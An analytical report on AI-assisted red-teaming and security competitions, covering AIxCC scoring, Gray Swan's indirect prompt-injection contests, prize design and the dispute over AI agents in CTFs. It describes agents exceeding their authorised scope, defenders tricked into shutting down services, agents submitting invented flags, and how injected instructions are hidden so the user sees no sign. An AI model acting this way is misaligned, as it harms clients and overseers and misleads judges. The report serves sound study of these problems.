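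Sharing a model also made people's work more alike. Yu and colleagues report that people who used the agent tended to converge on similar attack paths. On average, about three people in that group made each distinct finding, compared with just under two in the unaided group. Some of this overlap is unavoidable when people each find more of a limited number of flaws.

Wallace and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in early experiments, where an attacker trained against a single defender often ended up using only a few kinds of attack. Training against many defenders produced more varied attacks. GPT-Red has still had less training with images, long conversations and attempts to obtain harmful content, so human testers might add the most in those areas.

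People have blind spots too. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people involved in red-teaming generative AI in China. One said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. An outsider could help, but so could an agent built on a different model. Blind spots are therefore a reason to use varied attackers, whether human or AI.

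### Directing agents and answering for them

Directing an agent kept people busy in Yu and colleagues' trial. The 20 people with an agent intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight and a half minutes each. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth, they restricted or stopped it.

Accountability is another reason to have a person in charge. Somebody has to decide which systems an agent may touch, and a client needs someone to hold responsible if it touches others, because an agent can't pay damages or lose a licence. But having a person in charge doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within scope. The people with the agent took 505 out-of-scope actions, compared with eight by the unaided group, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505.

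Supervision may still have helped, since the agent working alone went out of scope more often than 16 of the 20 people who directed one. But supervision clearly wasn't enough, and someone who steps in every few minutes can't inspect every command, so the range has to enforce the scope as well.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and their answers suggest that the problem grows as people delegate more. Among the 60 who usually give the AI a whole goal to pursue, 43% listed the AI straying from the scope or safety limits among their most frequent problems, compared with only one of the 18 who use AI for small pieces of work.

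Defenders need supervision for a different reason, which is that opponents can trick them. At a CCDC regional in 2026, AI defenders shut down their own services after reading a misleading message from the red team. Organisers could require a person to approve such changes and still let the agents read logs and look for intruders at full speed. But an automated attacker might cross a network while the defending agent waits for permission. Organisers could test whether the delay or the occasional mistake does more damage.

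It is less clear how much human advice improves an automated player. In a 2026 AI control trial, human feedback helped an automated defender slightly but did not measurably help an automated attacker. The trial tested only one pairing of attacker and defender.

### Who checks the claims?

People are still useful for checking claimed wins and repairs. In the study of the AI Cyber Challenge, human readers caught wrong repairs that had passed every automatic check. However, people may check less carefully when software has already given them an answer.

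Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, divided up the work of testing an AI shopping assistant with this in mind. They gave each task one of three levels of automation:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Automated | Grouping the finished reports to show patterns |
| AI suggests, a person decides | Choosing attacks, spotting failures, writing reports |
| Left to people | Reading the assistant's replies and deciding what to try next, deciding which failures matter |

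When 71 people tested the assistant, their average attack success rate was 4.0% without AI help and 14.2% with it. They officially had the final say on what counted as a failure, but they often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change.

Trusting the AI helpers is riskier because they and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so a person who relies on the helpers may miss any problems that both they and the assistant tend to miss. Asking people for their own verdict before showing them the helpers' might help, though it would take longer.

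Human judges also need more knowledge to tell whether an answer is dangerous as models become more capable, a problem OpenAI predicted in 2024. Someone judging answers about advanced biology may have to be a biologist. In penetration testing, experts can still judge findings fairly consistently. In Yu and colleagues' trial, two experts independently rated the 128 distinct findings and agreed on 115, and a third helped to settle the rest.

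Employers can also pressure the people who run a test. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another said that furious managers had ordered his team to stop its attacks. German umpires faced a similar problem when they had to rule on the Kaiser's manoeuvres. Software has no career to protect, but the same managers can change its settings or decide not to publish its results, so an outside judge is a better remedy than an automated one.

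### Sparing people harmful material

Red-teaming a chatbot or image generator can mean looking at violent or sexual material for hours. Ren and colleagues report that most companies gave their red-teamers no formal psychological support. One interviewee said that managers had gradually moved the work on AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

Automation could reduce this burden, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026) gives that as one reason for the interest in automated red teaming. But another of Ren and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that people label harmful material to train the automated tools, so someone has to look at it first. People who stay on as judges also have to see what the attacks produced. Software can at least filter out the obvious cases, so each person sees less. Employers could also offer counselling and share the work more fairly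 without waiting for better tools.

### Do red-teamers rely on the tools yet?

Ren and colleagues asked 15 people in their main study about automated red-teaming tools. Eleven had high hopes for the tools but didn't rely on them, and described them as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. A few used AI for particular tasks, including one who used ChatGPT to produce more test material than a small team could write by hand. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

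AI tools are now routine, at least in penetration testing. In Yu and colleagues' survey, published in November 2026, 159 of 167 respondents (95%) had used language models for this work in the previous 12 months. Most of these users primarily used agents, and only 9% mainly used a chatbot. But 87% of the users still had to intervene, and 75% substantially checked the output before acting on it. The finding that red-teamers mostly do without automated tools therefore looks out of date, though they still have some of their distrust.

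The two studies can't measure the change exactly. They cover different kinds of red teaming, and Yu and colleagues recruited respondents through security communities and personal contacts, where people who like AI tools may have been more willing to answer.

Yu and colleagues also asked what should happen if AI could do all the technical work by itself. Even then, 85% of respondents would keep people involved. Of these, 65.5% cited control of risks and safety limits as a reason, and 53.5% cited checking the results. Although many respondents work in security and have an interest in keeping their jobs, their main worry is reasonable, because the trial found that agents often went out of scope even with a person in charge.

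### Keeping human skill alive

If agents do all the routine attacks, beginners may lose the practice that would make them good directors and judges. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the university CTF that Tang and colleagues studied, less experienced players gave their AI assistants vague instructions, which suggests that directing an agent well takes some skill. But an engineer with no security experience built the winning entry in Find Evil!, the contest for agents that investigate break-ins. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to find out whether their skills are declining.

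A company also needs people who can take over if its agents stop working or refuse to help during an attack. But people can keep up the necessary skills without playing in every game. A university can hold some exercises without AI, and a company can have its staff defend a practice network by hand a few times a year, while agents do most of the attacking in tests of its real network.

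## What should a large competition reward?

The organiser of a security competition usually wants entrants to find many different weaknesses, prove that they are real and disclose them, while entrants want prize money and a high rank. Mechanism design is the study of rules under which self-interested players produce the result the organiser wants.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* argues that removing a bad incentive usually means giving something up. An auction is the standard example. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, bidding less no longer lowers the price, so bidders can be honest. But the seller loses something, because the price no longer depends on how much the winner was willing to pay.

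### The AI Cyber Challenge's scoring rule

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which automated systems found and repaired flaws in open-source software, published its rule before the final. Under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), proof of a flaw was worth up to 2 points, a repair up to 6, and a correct verdict on someone else's bug report up to 1. Repairs counted for most because they solve the software developer's problem, whereas a proof only demonstrates it. All three lost value steadily until the deadline:

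share of full value = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A system could earn more by pairing a proof with the repair that fixed it. A correct pair added half the combined value of its two parts, and a wrong pair subtracted the same amount. Linking either part to a bug report could add up to 3 points more. Here is an example for a 12-hour task:

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
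| Proof after 3 hours | 2 × 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Repair after 6 hours | 6 × 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Correct pairing | half of 6.25 | 3.125 |
| Total | | 9.375 |

If the repair fixed a different flaw from the one in the proof, pairing them subtracted 3.125 points and left a total of 3.125. Pairing therefore raised the expected score only if the chance of a correct match was above about 50%. Most systems could easily meet that threshold because they built each repair from a particular proof. Zhang and colleagues found that 91 of the 99 pairings in the final were correct.

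Waiting an hour lowered a repair's score by a quarter of a point in a 12-hour task and by half a point in a 6-hour one. Shellphish's system still waited at least an hour so that it could submit the smallest set of repairs that covered every proof it had, because surplus repairs counted as errors. Shellphish ended with the smallest accuracy penalty of any team, 0.1 points, though its strict testing of repairs probably helped too.

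### When a doubtful finding pays

To penalise errors, AIxCC multiplied a system's points on each task by

1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of its submissions on that task that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the system kept 99.99% of its points, at 50% it kept 93.75%, and at 40% it kept 87%.

Suppose a system has ten accurate submissions on a task, worth 40 points before any penalty. Just before the deadline, it has one more repair that would be worth 3 points if right but may be wrong.

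| Wrong submissions so far | Loss if the repair is wrong | Gain if it is right | Submitting pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 3.08 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 3.29 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 3.45 | 13% |

A system with no past errors should therefore submit even a repair that is 99% likely to be wrong. Past errors raise the minimum chance of being correct that justifies a submission, but in this example that minimum levels off at about 13%. For a last-minute proof, which is worth only one point, the minimum after ten errors is 27%.

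Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to punish spam but tolerate reasonable error rates, so that teams would try new techniques. The formula does this fairly well, but it doesn't reflect the work that errors create for a maintainer, who has to read a wrong repair even if the ten before it were good. With a flat penalty of one point per error, the 3-point repair would be worth submitting for any team that had more than a 25% chance of being right. A flat penalty would also discourage weaker teams from trying.

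The multiplier deters guessing least on a task where a system has earned nothing, because there are no points to reduce. If the system makes 20 guesses and one is a repair worth 6 points, it keeps 19% of those points, or about 1.1, which is more than it had before. The organisers therefore added a written ban on exploiting the scoring algorithm without addressing flaws. They also banned unrealistic repairs, such as fixing a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

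The two least accurate of the leading teams submitted their wrong repairs in bursts on one or two tasks, which limited the points they lost because the penalty applied to each task separately. Theori was right 44% of the time overall and would have lost about 10% of its points if its accuracy had been the same on every task. It lost 7%, and would have finished second without the penalty.

Rules can't cover every problem, and organisers who improvise can spoil a result, as the controllers did in Millennium Challenge. AIxCC had a procedure, written in advance, for problems the organisers couldn't settle during a round. DARPA's leaders could decide the matter themselves or give the teams a list of options and 24 hours to vote.

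### A public contest against 13 AI models

People attacking AI models can produce far more findings than AIxCC's seven systems did, so the organiser has to decide which ones to reward. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Gray Swan hosted, with a $40,000 prize pool. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the research. Participants used prompt injection, hiding instructions in places such as an email or a code comment. An attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user.

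The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably do worse, because the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers had also switched off the extra filters that some developers put around their models.

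Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models had the three lowest success rates. The platform hid the models' names and labelled them differently for each participant, which made it harder to favour or target a particular company.

At those average rates, one success takes about 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. If the prize for a success is the same on both, a typical entrant earns 17 times as much per attempt by attacking Gemini. The organiser then gets many successful attacks on weak models and few on strong ones. When Dziemian and colleagues collected up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, they got 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Claude Opus 4.5.

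Those 44 attacks were unusually informative. Dziemian and colleagues reran all 2,679 collected attacks on every model. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had originally beaten, so a single success doesn't prove that an attack is reliable.

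One attack on a strong model often exposes a weakness in many others, which is a good reason to pay more for difficult targets. It doesn't show that the price should be 17 times higher. There were only 44 such attacks, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer naturally. The organiser may also want to pay less when a participant reuses the same attack on weaker models.

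A competition can wait for the results before deciding how many points each challenge is worth. In a contest about attacking an AI email assistant, each combination of scenario, model and defence was a level. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) explains that teams got bonus points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few others solved. The organisers therefore didn't have to guess the difficulty in advance. But teams couldn't know what a level would be worth, and they had a reason to keep their methods secret because they lost points whenever another team solved the same level.

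### Gray Swan's prizes

An earlier and larger contest shows how Gray Swan divides its prize money. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ran for a month in spring 2025, split $171,800 like this:

| Prize | Total | How entrants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | $86,000 | Breaking the most combinations of model and behaviour |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | An equal payment for each counted success |
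| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for being first to break a model on all of a week's targets |
| Wrong refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

The prize for wrong refusals is a sensible check on models that look secure only because they refuse nearly everything.

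The contest was also cheap for the number of findings. *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports more than two million attempts and 60,000 successful violations, or less than $3 of prize money per violation. Many of the violations were probably similar, though, so each new idea cost much more.

### Duplicates, variants and hoarding

AIxCC treated two proofs as duplicates if they triggered the same underlying flaw. It scored only the last one, so resubmitting usually lost points. It didn't count earlier duplicates as errors, because extra proofs help to test repairs. Deciding what counts as the same flaw is difficult. One program contained five nearly identical flaws on different lines of one function, and some systems' filters treated them as one flaw and discarded real findings.

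When attacks are written in ordinary language, exact copies are easy to remove but rewordings are harder to recognise. Gray Swan's 2025 rules gave each person one credit per combination of model and behaviour, so 20 versions of an attack on the same target earned no more credit than one version. An entrant could still use one idea on many targets. In the later contest, one participant's template accounted for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

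Paying only once for that template would save money, but it would also remove the reason to find out how widely it worked, which is the most worrying thing about it. A compromise is to pay less for each further use, much as Amazon did with similar attacks in its tournaments. AIxCC's *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview v1.0* (2023), a draft for the semifinal, included a "Diversity Multiplier", but the scoring formula for the final has none.

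People can judge originality directly. At a small contest described in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, a panel gave $250 each to the four most interesting attacks. This rewards new ideas better than a formula does, but entrants can't predict the panel's taste, and no panel could carefully compare 8,648 successful attacks.

Entrants may also hold back a finding until it is worth more. AIxCC discourages this by lowering the value of a finding over time, and Gray Swan by giving prizes for first breaks. But rewarding speed also encourages hurried work and favors people who are free at the start. Gray Swan released new targets on Saturdays at 1 p.m. Eastern time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. The DEF CON contest avoided these problems by not rewarding speed.

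A recurring contest gives entrants another reason to save an attack. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its prompt injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026. But saving an attack is risky because someone else may submit it first or the next models may resist it.

### Gaming the judge

An entrant who gets instant verdicts from an automated judge can learn to satisfy the judge without achieving the goal. Gray Swan's later contest used two judges for most scenarios. Ordinary software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether the reply hid the attack. An attack needed a score above 7 on each criterion. Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold based on experience with earlier contests and didn't test it on this one.

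Two features made the AI judge harder to manipulate. The judge couldn't see the attacker's text, so attackers couldn't use that text to give it instructions directly, though it had less evidence about what had happened. Participants could also see an agent's response without a verdict, and had to request judging separately. They did so 67,634 times, about once for every four attempts.

In the 2025 contest, entrants could appeal the judge's decisions to experts from the UK and US government institutes. Appeals correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because entrants have no reason to report a success that the judge wrongly accepted. Organisers therefore also need to check a random sample of accepted attacks, which takes expert time.

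### Collusion

The shared pools in Gray Swan's 2025 contest also gave entrants a reason to collude. Suppose entrants share $15,000 for 3,000 successful attacks, so each attack is worth $5. A person with 100 successful attacks earns $500. If that person secretly gives the attacks to a friend who submits them too, there are 3,100 successes worth $4.84 each, and the pair earns $968. The organiser pays almost twice as much for the same 100 attacks, and the other entrants earn less.

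Gray Swan banned multiple registrations and told entrants to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the contest. The secrecy rule is hard to enforce when entrants talk privately. It also prevents honest cooperation, which might produce better attacks than individuals can find alone. Organizers could permit some cooperation by letting teams register and paying each team once for a finding, though separate teams could still collude.

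### Harming rivals to gain rank

When only rank matters, lowering a rival's score helps a player as much as raising their own. Caspar Oesterheld, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, illustrates this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Suppose a player sometimes gets a secret chance to make the opponent lose 100 points, without gaining or losing any themselves. A player who just wants points has no reason to do it, but one who wants to finish above the opponent always will, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

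Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups. Players in group A play only against group B, and the organiser ranks each group separately, so nobody competes for rank with an opponent. This provides less information about each player, because with 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39. Spectators might also combine the two rankings, which would bring the bad incentive back.

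Red versus blue contests can easily use this arrangement because they already have two groups. In Amazon's tournaments, attackers played only defenders, and an attacker's bad result helped a defender's rank only through the points for defending well. An attack/defence CTF is more exposed because all teams share one ranking and any team can concentrate its attacks on the leader.

Harming rivals can help the organiser. In AIxCC, a repair had to stop every proof that any team had submitted for that flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a team could therefore use its proofs to defeat other teams' repairs and lower their accuracy. This tested the repairs harder, even if the motive was selfish. The organiser should allow attacks on a rival's work that reveal something, and forbid those that only waste the rival's time or break its equipment.

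### One large prize or many small ones?

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, by the economists Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela (2001), gives the classic theoretical answer. In their model, entrants differ in ability, know only their own, and cannot recover their effort if they lose. The organiser has a fixed prize budget and wants as much total effort as possible. A single prize is best if each additional hour of work is no harder for an entrant than the last. If each additional hour is harder than the last, several prizes can be better.

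A small example shows why. Suppose there are three entrants, whose abilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A unit of effort costs the ablest possible entrant $1, and someone with half that ability $2. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own effort, an entrant with ability v puts in

(2/3)v³ × first prize + (v² − (4/3)v³) × second prize

With a budget of $12,000, the efforts are:

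| Ability | One prize of $12,000 | Prizes of $8,000 and $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 125 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Average over all abilities | 2,000 | 1,333 |

The second prize doubles the effort of the weak entrant but halves that of the strongest, who can now afford to come second.

However, a red-team organiser wants to find many kinds of weakness, not just to maximise total effort. Ten people with different ideas may find more kinds than one expert who works ten times as long, which favours many small prizes. But small prizes may add little. In the contest with 13 models, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. A mixture such as Gray Swan's seems reasonable, with most of the money for the strongest entrants and some to attract new ones.

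Large prizes for the top few also encourage entrants to take risks. Oesterheld compares a strategy that reliably scores 90 with one that scores 100 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The first is far better on average, but if 90 isn't enough for a prize, an entrant should choose the second. This may be useful when the entrants are attackers, since an organiser can benefit from one brilliant attack and ignore the failures. But it is a bad way to choose a defence, which has to work consistently.

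There is less practical evidence than theory. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, examined 814 US government contests from 2010 to 2020, which offered about $243 million in total. They conclude that prizes should reflect the work required, but that a large prize isn't always necessary. A contest with $20,000 in prizes and the Cyber Grand Challenge, with a $2 million first prize, both produced solutions that did what their organisers wanted. But these are examples of success, and agencies didn't run the same contest with different prizes, so they can't show which prize structure works best.

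Rewards outside the contest may matter more than the prize. After Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth $8 million and then $45 million to develop and deploy it. Gray Swan offered its ten most successful entrants faster job interviews. So even if an organiser splits the prize money evenly, first place may still be worth far more than second.

AIxCC also paid entrants before the final. DARPA (2025) put the total at more than $29 million, of which $8.5 million went to the top three teams in the final ($4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million). Early payments let small teams take part even if they couldn't afford two years of work for an uncertain prize.

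### Bug bounties

Bug bounties are open-ended contests. A company publishes which systems are in scope and how much it pays for flaws, and usually pays only the first person to report each valid flaw. There is no final ranking, so entrants have little reason to harm each other or take big risks to finish first. The risk that someone else will report a flaw first also discourages them from holding it back. But the company has to check every report, and people who send false ones usually lose nothing.

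AI has made that problem worse, because a convincing report now takes almost no effort to write. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer program curl, closed its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. His post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* says that the share of reports describing real flaws had fallen from above 15% to below 5%. If checking a report takes an hour, finding one real flaw now takes more than 20 hours on average, up from less than seven.

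A bounty could require each report to include a working proof that software can test, as AIxCC did for its discovery points. This would reject most invented flaws with little effort, but it would also exclude flaws that are easy to see and hard to trigger. Three AIxCC teams built systems that could repair such flaws without a proof. The bounty could also charge a deposit and return it for honest reports. That would deter spam, but it would also deter some good researchers who can't afford the deposit, and Oesterheld warns that entry fees may bring a contest under gambling law.

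AI developers have also begun to sponsor bounties with a fixed end date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injection attacks on agents as deployed to customers. Gray Swan ran the bounty, and the AI company Reflection co-sponsored it with other developers. A short bounty lets sponsors arrange enough staff to check the reports, but it won't catch flaws that the next update introduces.

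### Who gets the findings?

Before the contest starts, organisers have to decide who will receive the findings, because entrants may hold back if they distrust the recipient. Gray Swan, which sells AI security products, promised entrants in 2025 that it wouldn't train its own defences on their attacks.

After the contest with 13 models, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The CAISI and UK AISI researchers received the full data. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. Outsiders can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full collection of attacks, but they can't inspect the collection.

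Other organisers have published more. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) released all 208,095 submissions from Microsoft's contest, so anyone can check the results or test a new defence against them. The release also gives attackers a large set of examples, although many will stop working as models and defences change.

Software flaws need a different timetable because a repair can remove the danger. DARPA required that any real flaws be disclosed privately to the software's maintainers, and Zhang and colleagues withheld the details while maintainers worked on the unrepaired flaws. The teams agreed to release their systems as open source after the final, so the public could use the winning methods without first learning about every unrepaired flaw.

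Attacks on AI models are harder to disclose safely, because one attack can affect many companies and may have no complete fix. If each developer sees only the attacks on its own closed models, Google doesn't receive the 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5, even though many of them also work on Gemini. Sharing every successful attack with all developers would solve this, but it would give each company a detailed list of its competitors' weaknesses. CAISI and UK AISI hold the full data and don't sell models, so they could warn the affected developers privately.

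## Can a competition stay fair when entrants bring AI agents?

Organisers can keep a contest fair if they run the agents themselves or watch the players in person. In an open online contest, where people play from home, nobody can reliably tell how much of the work an agent did. Most CTF players compete in this kind of contest, and in the spring of 2026 players began to argue publicly about whether the results still meant anything.

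### The dispute over open CTFs

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who had competed for a leading international team, argues that open online CTFs no longer measure human skill. A team can write a program that starts an agent on every challenge, let the agents run for an hour, and then work only on the challenges the agents couldn't solve. A team that refuses to do this is slower. More agents and longer runs cost more money, so the author calls such contests "pay-to-win".

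The author accepts that agents still can't solve everything in the hardest finals, but few people reach those finals, and they qualify through easier rounds. The author also worries about beginners, who used to see themselves climb the scoreboard as they learned. If teams with agents hold all the places above them, beginners have a reason to use agents before they understand what the agents are doing. The author points out that chess players train with computers but can't use them during a match.

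*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares six years of data from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's large student contest, and its results support the claim about scoreboards. In 2025, 1,500 points separated the first team from the fiftieth. In 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five.

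Kearns and colleagues had to infer that AI caused the jump in perfect scores, because the platform can't monitor what people run on their own computers. They argue that leaked answers weren't the cause, because teams solved new challenges as soon as the contest opened, and they judge that the challenges were as hard as before. AI is the most likely explanation, especially since BSides San Francisco had a similar jump that year.

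The evidence that people are learning less is weaker. Of the players who returned for a second contest before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But a percentile compares each player with everyone else, so a player can learn a lot and still drop if newcomers improve faster. The later group was also larger and probably less specialised.

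Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026) replies that directing AI is now part of the skill. Its example is an April 2026 contest for British financial firms, won by a two-person team that combined machine learning knowledge with long penetration testing experience and ran several agents. Tang and colleagues' study also suggested that directing agents takes some skill, but the essay's author objects that most of the software needed to manage agents in a CTF is free or easy to generate, so a high rank isn't good evidence of skill with AI either. The contest doesn't settle the question, because the winning team had both expertise and agents.

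Another reply is that the format can change. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) agrees that puzzle CTFs have become pay-to-win and announces that the security firm OtterSec will spend $100,000 on alternatives. In a puzzle CTF, a team either has the flag or doesn't, so teams with good agents all finish near the maximum score. Debono prefers challenges where solutions compete against each other. In one from June 2026, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then build bots to beat the other teams.

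Debono thinks the ranking reflected each team's effort, but doesn't yet know how to build such challenges for cryptography or web security. Direct competition breaks ties, but a rich team can still use more agents to test more strategies, and Debono notes that language models are good at improving a score in small steps.

Many players seem less upset than the essay suggests. *CTFs and AI* reports that 80% of those who completed a feedback form for Ph0wn CTF 2026 held no grudge against AI, though players who had already given up on CTFs wouldn't have been there to fill it in.

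### What happened when organisers banned AI

RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, banned teams from using AI to solve challenges autonomously in its contest. The contest ran online from 3 to 5 April 2026, according to CTFtime, a site that lists CTFs and ranks teams. To help enforce the ban, the rules required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so a team that submitted several in a few minutes couldn't claim to have been saving them up.

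The organisers designed some challenges to take a good player 20 to 30 minutes and an AI model almost no time. They asked suspiciously fast teams to explain their solutions. People who had done the work usually explained it with enthusiasm, while many others sent polished text that an AI had obviously written. Invented flags were the clearest sign of AI use, because an agent that can't solve a challenge sometimes guesses a plausible flag, while a person who had worked through the challenge would have no reason to submit one.

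The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Thirty-six of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's world ranking took part, and the organisers disqualified all but eight of them. If those decisions were right, the essay's author has good reason to distrust the rankings.

About 20 teams appealed, and the organisers reversed one decision. That suggests they made few mistakes, although they were reviewing their own judgments. They probably missed many more offenders, because they checked only the teams near the top of the scoreboard. They also weren't sure that the same signs would still identify offenders six months later.

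The rule's wording also caused trouble. The organisers meant it to cover giving a model any of the challenge files, but a player who asked a chatbot for help with one step might not have thought of that as autonomous use. One player on CTFtime complained of "vague rules leading to half of the scoreboard banned".

The organisers also concluded that employees of two AI companies, Anthropic and Z.ai, had run two of the banned teams. Anthropic describes itself as a "legitimate entrant" in public competitions, where it can compare Claude with people of many skill levels. Making this comparison in a contest that bans AI harms the other entrants. After RITSEC complained, someone from Anthropic said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat.

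Enforcement takes a lot of work. *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* (2026) describes how the organisers of BYUCTF, another student contest, banned so many teams for cheating that they had to delay the scoreboard for days.

LakeCTF, a Swiss contest, relies on trust instead. *The no-LLM policy* prohibits everything from agents to automatic code completion, on the grounds that everyone can understand a total ban. It also states that the organisers won't enforce the ban, because they can't stop entrants from running models on their own computers. This avoids RITSEC's confusion over wording, but teams that follow the ban can't know whether they lost to a team that broke it.

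### Separate rankings and contests on site

Some organisers let teams choose to compete in a separate ranking for those who limit their AI use. UMassCTF (2026) offered the same challenges in two divisions. The "Old Fashioned" division allowed chatbots as learning aids but not agents that solve a challenge by themselves, and only the regular division had prizes. KalmarCTF had a separate scoreboard, also without prizes, for teams that declared they had used little AI. Several players praised the idea on CTFtime. Without prizes, teams have little reason to lie about their AI use, but the separate ranking is less useful to players who hope to win one.

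Cheating is harder when a contest is held on site. LakeCTF's 2026 final, which banned AI, brought ten teams to the Swiss university EPFL for eight hours. EPFL (2026) reports that the players enjoyed the ban and that scores ranged from 657 to 1,843, with no ties. AI was of little use for a few tasks, such as retrieving a plastic duck from a paddling pool with a piece of string. At a final in Singapore, players had seven minutes per attempt at a computer kiosk and couldn't bring their own devices to it (*TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*, 2026).

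But few people can attend, and an online qualifier often decides who does. Codegate, the South Korean contest, had 3,333 online entrants in 2026 for 19 team places and 20 junior places in its finals. According to the rules on CTFtime, the organisers reviewed the leading teams' written solutions before naming the finalists. Such a review can expose a team that doesn't understand its own answers, but a model can also help write a good explanation.

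Kearns and colleagues suggest using global contests mainly for practice, and comparing people in classrooms and clubs instead, where they can see each other work. That seems sensible for students who have a club, but someone learning alone would lose one of the few ways to get noticed.

### Contests built around agents

Organisers can also make building an agent the task. In the 2026 iCTF, a contest for schools and universities held in March, some challenges required teams to write an agent and upload it to the organisers' server, where it had to find the flag by itself. Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* explains that every team had to use the same framework, Agentish. In the high school division, 16 of the 39 challenges were of this kind, and teams submitted 310 flags in total, according to the ACTION Institute (2026), which helped run the contest.

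This arrangement shows whether an agent can work without its builders, but not who wrote it, since a student can ask a chatbot for the code. The organisers can also record everything the agent does. A South Korean contest that ended in December 2026 also asked finalists to build agents, and used four Korean AI models in the final (안, 2026, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*). If all teams must use the same models, a richer team can't gain an advantage by buying a better one.

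Codegate instead invited an AI agent as a guest. The university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum developed the agent, which played without human help. *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026) describes how the scoreboard showed it in purple among the 21 entrants in the general division. It was 18th an hour after the start, 7th three hours later and 18th again at the end. The brief rise may mean little, because an official said many teams had solved challenges but were still checking their answers before submitting them.

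*'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports that the agent also came second in the junior division, for individuals under 19, and that its rankings didn't affect the prizes. The winners used AI too, according to 유, although The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) presented the match as "machine speed against human intuition".

Labelling a guest is honest and easy, and it gives spectators a useful comparison. But a labelled guest can still distort the human ranking. At Codegate, a challenge was worth fewer points the more teams solved it. If a guest counts as one of those teams, its solutions can lower one human team's score more than another's and change who wins. Organisers should leave its solutions out of the calculation.

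### A study of contests designed for AI

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a competition that has required entrants to use language models since 2023. Its main comparison comes from 2025, when teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. Seventy-five teams registered, 38 took part and 22 made valid submissions. Teams could direct a model step by step, let an agent work alone, or combine the two.

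| How the team worked | Teams | Average number solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a model | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
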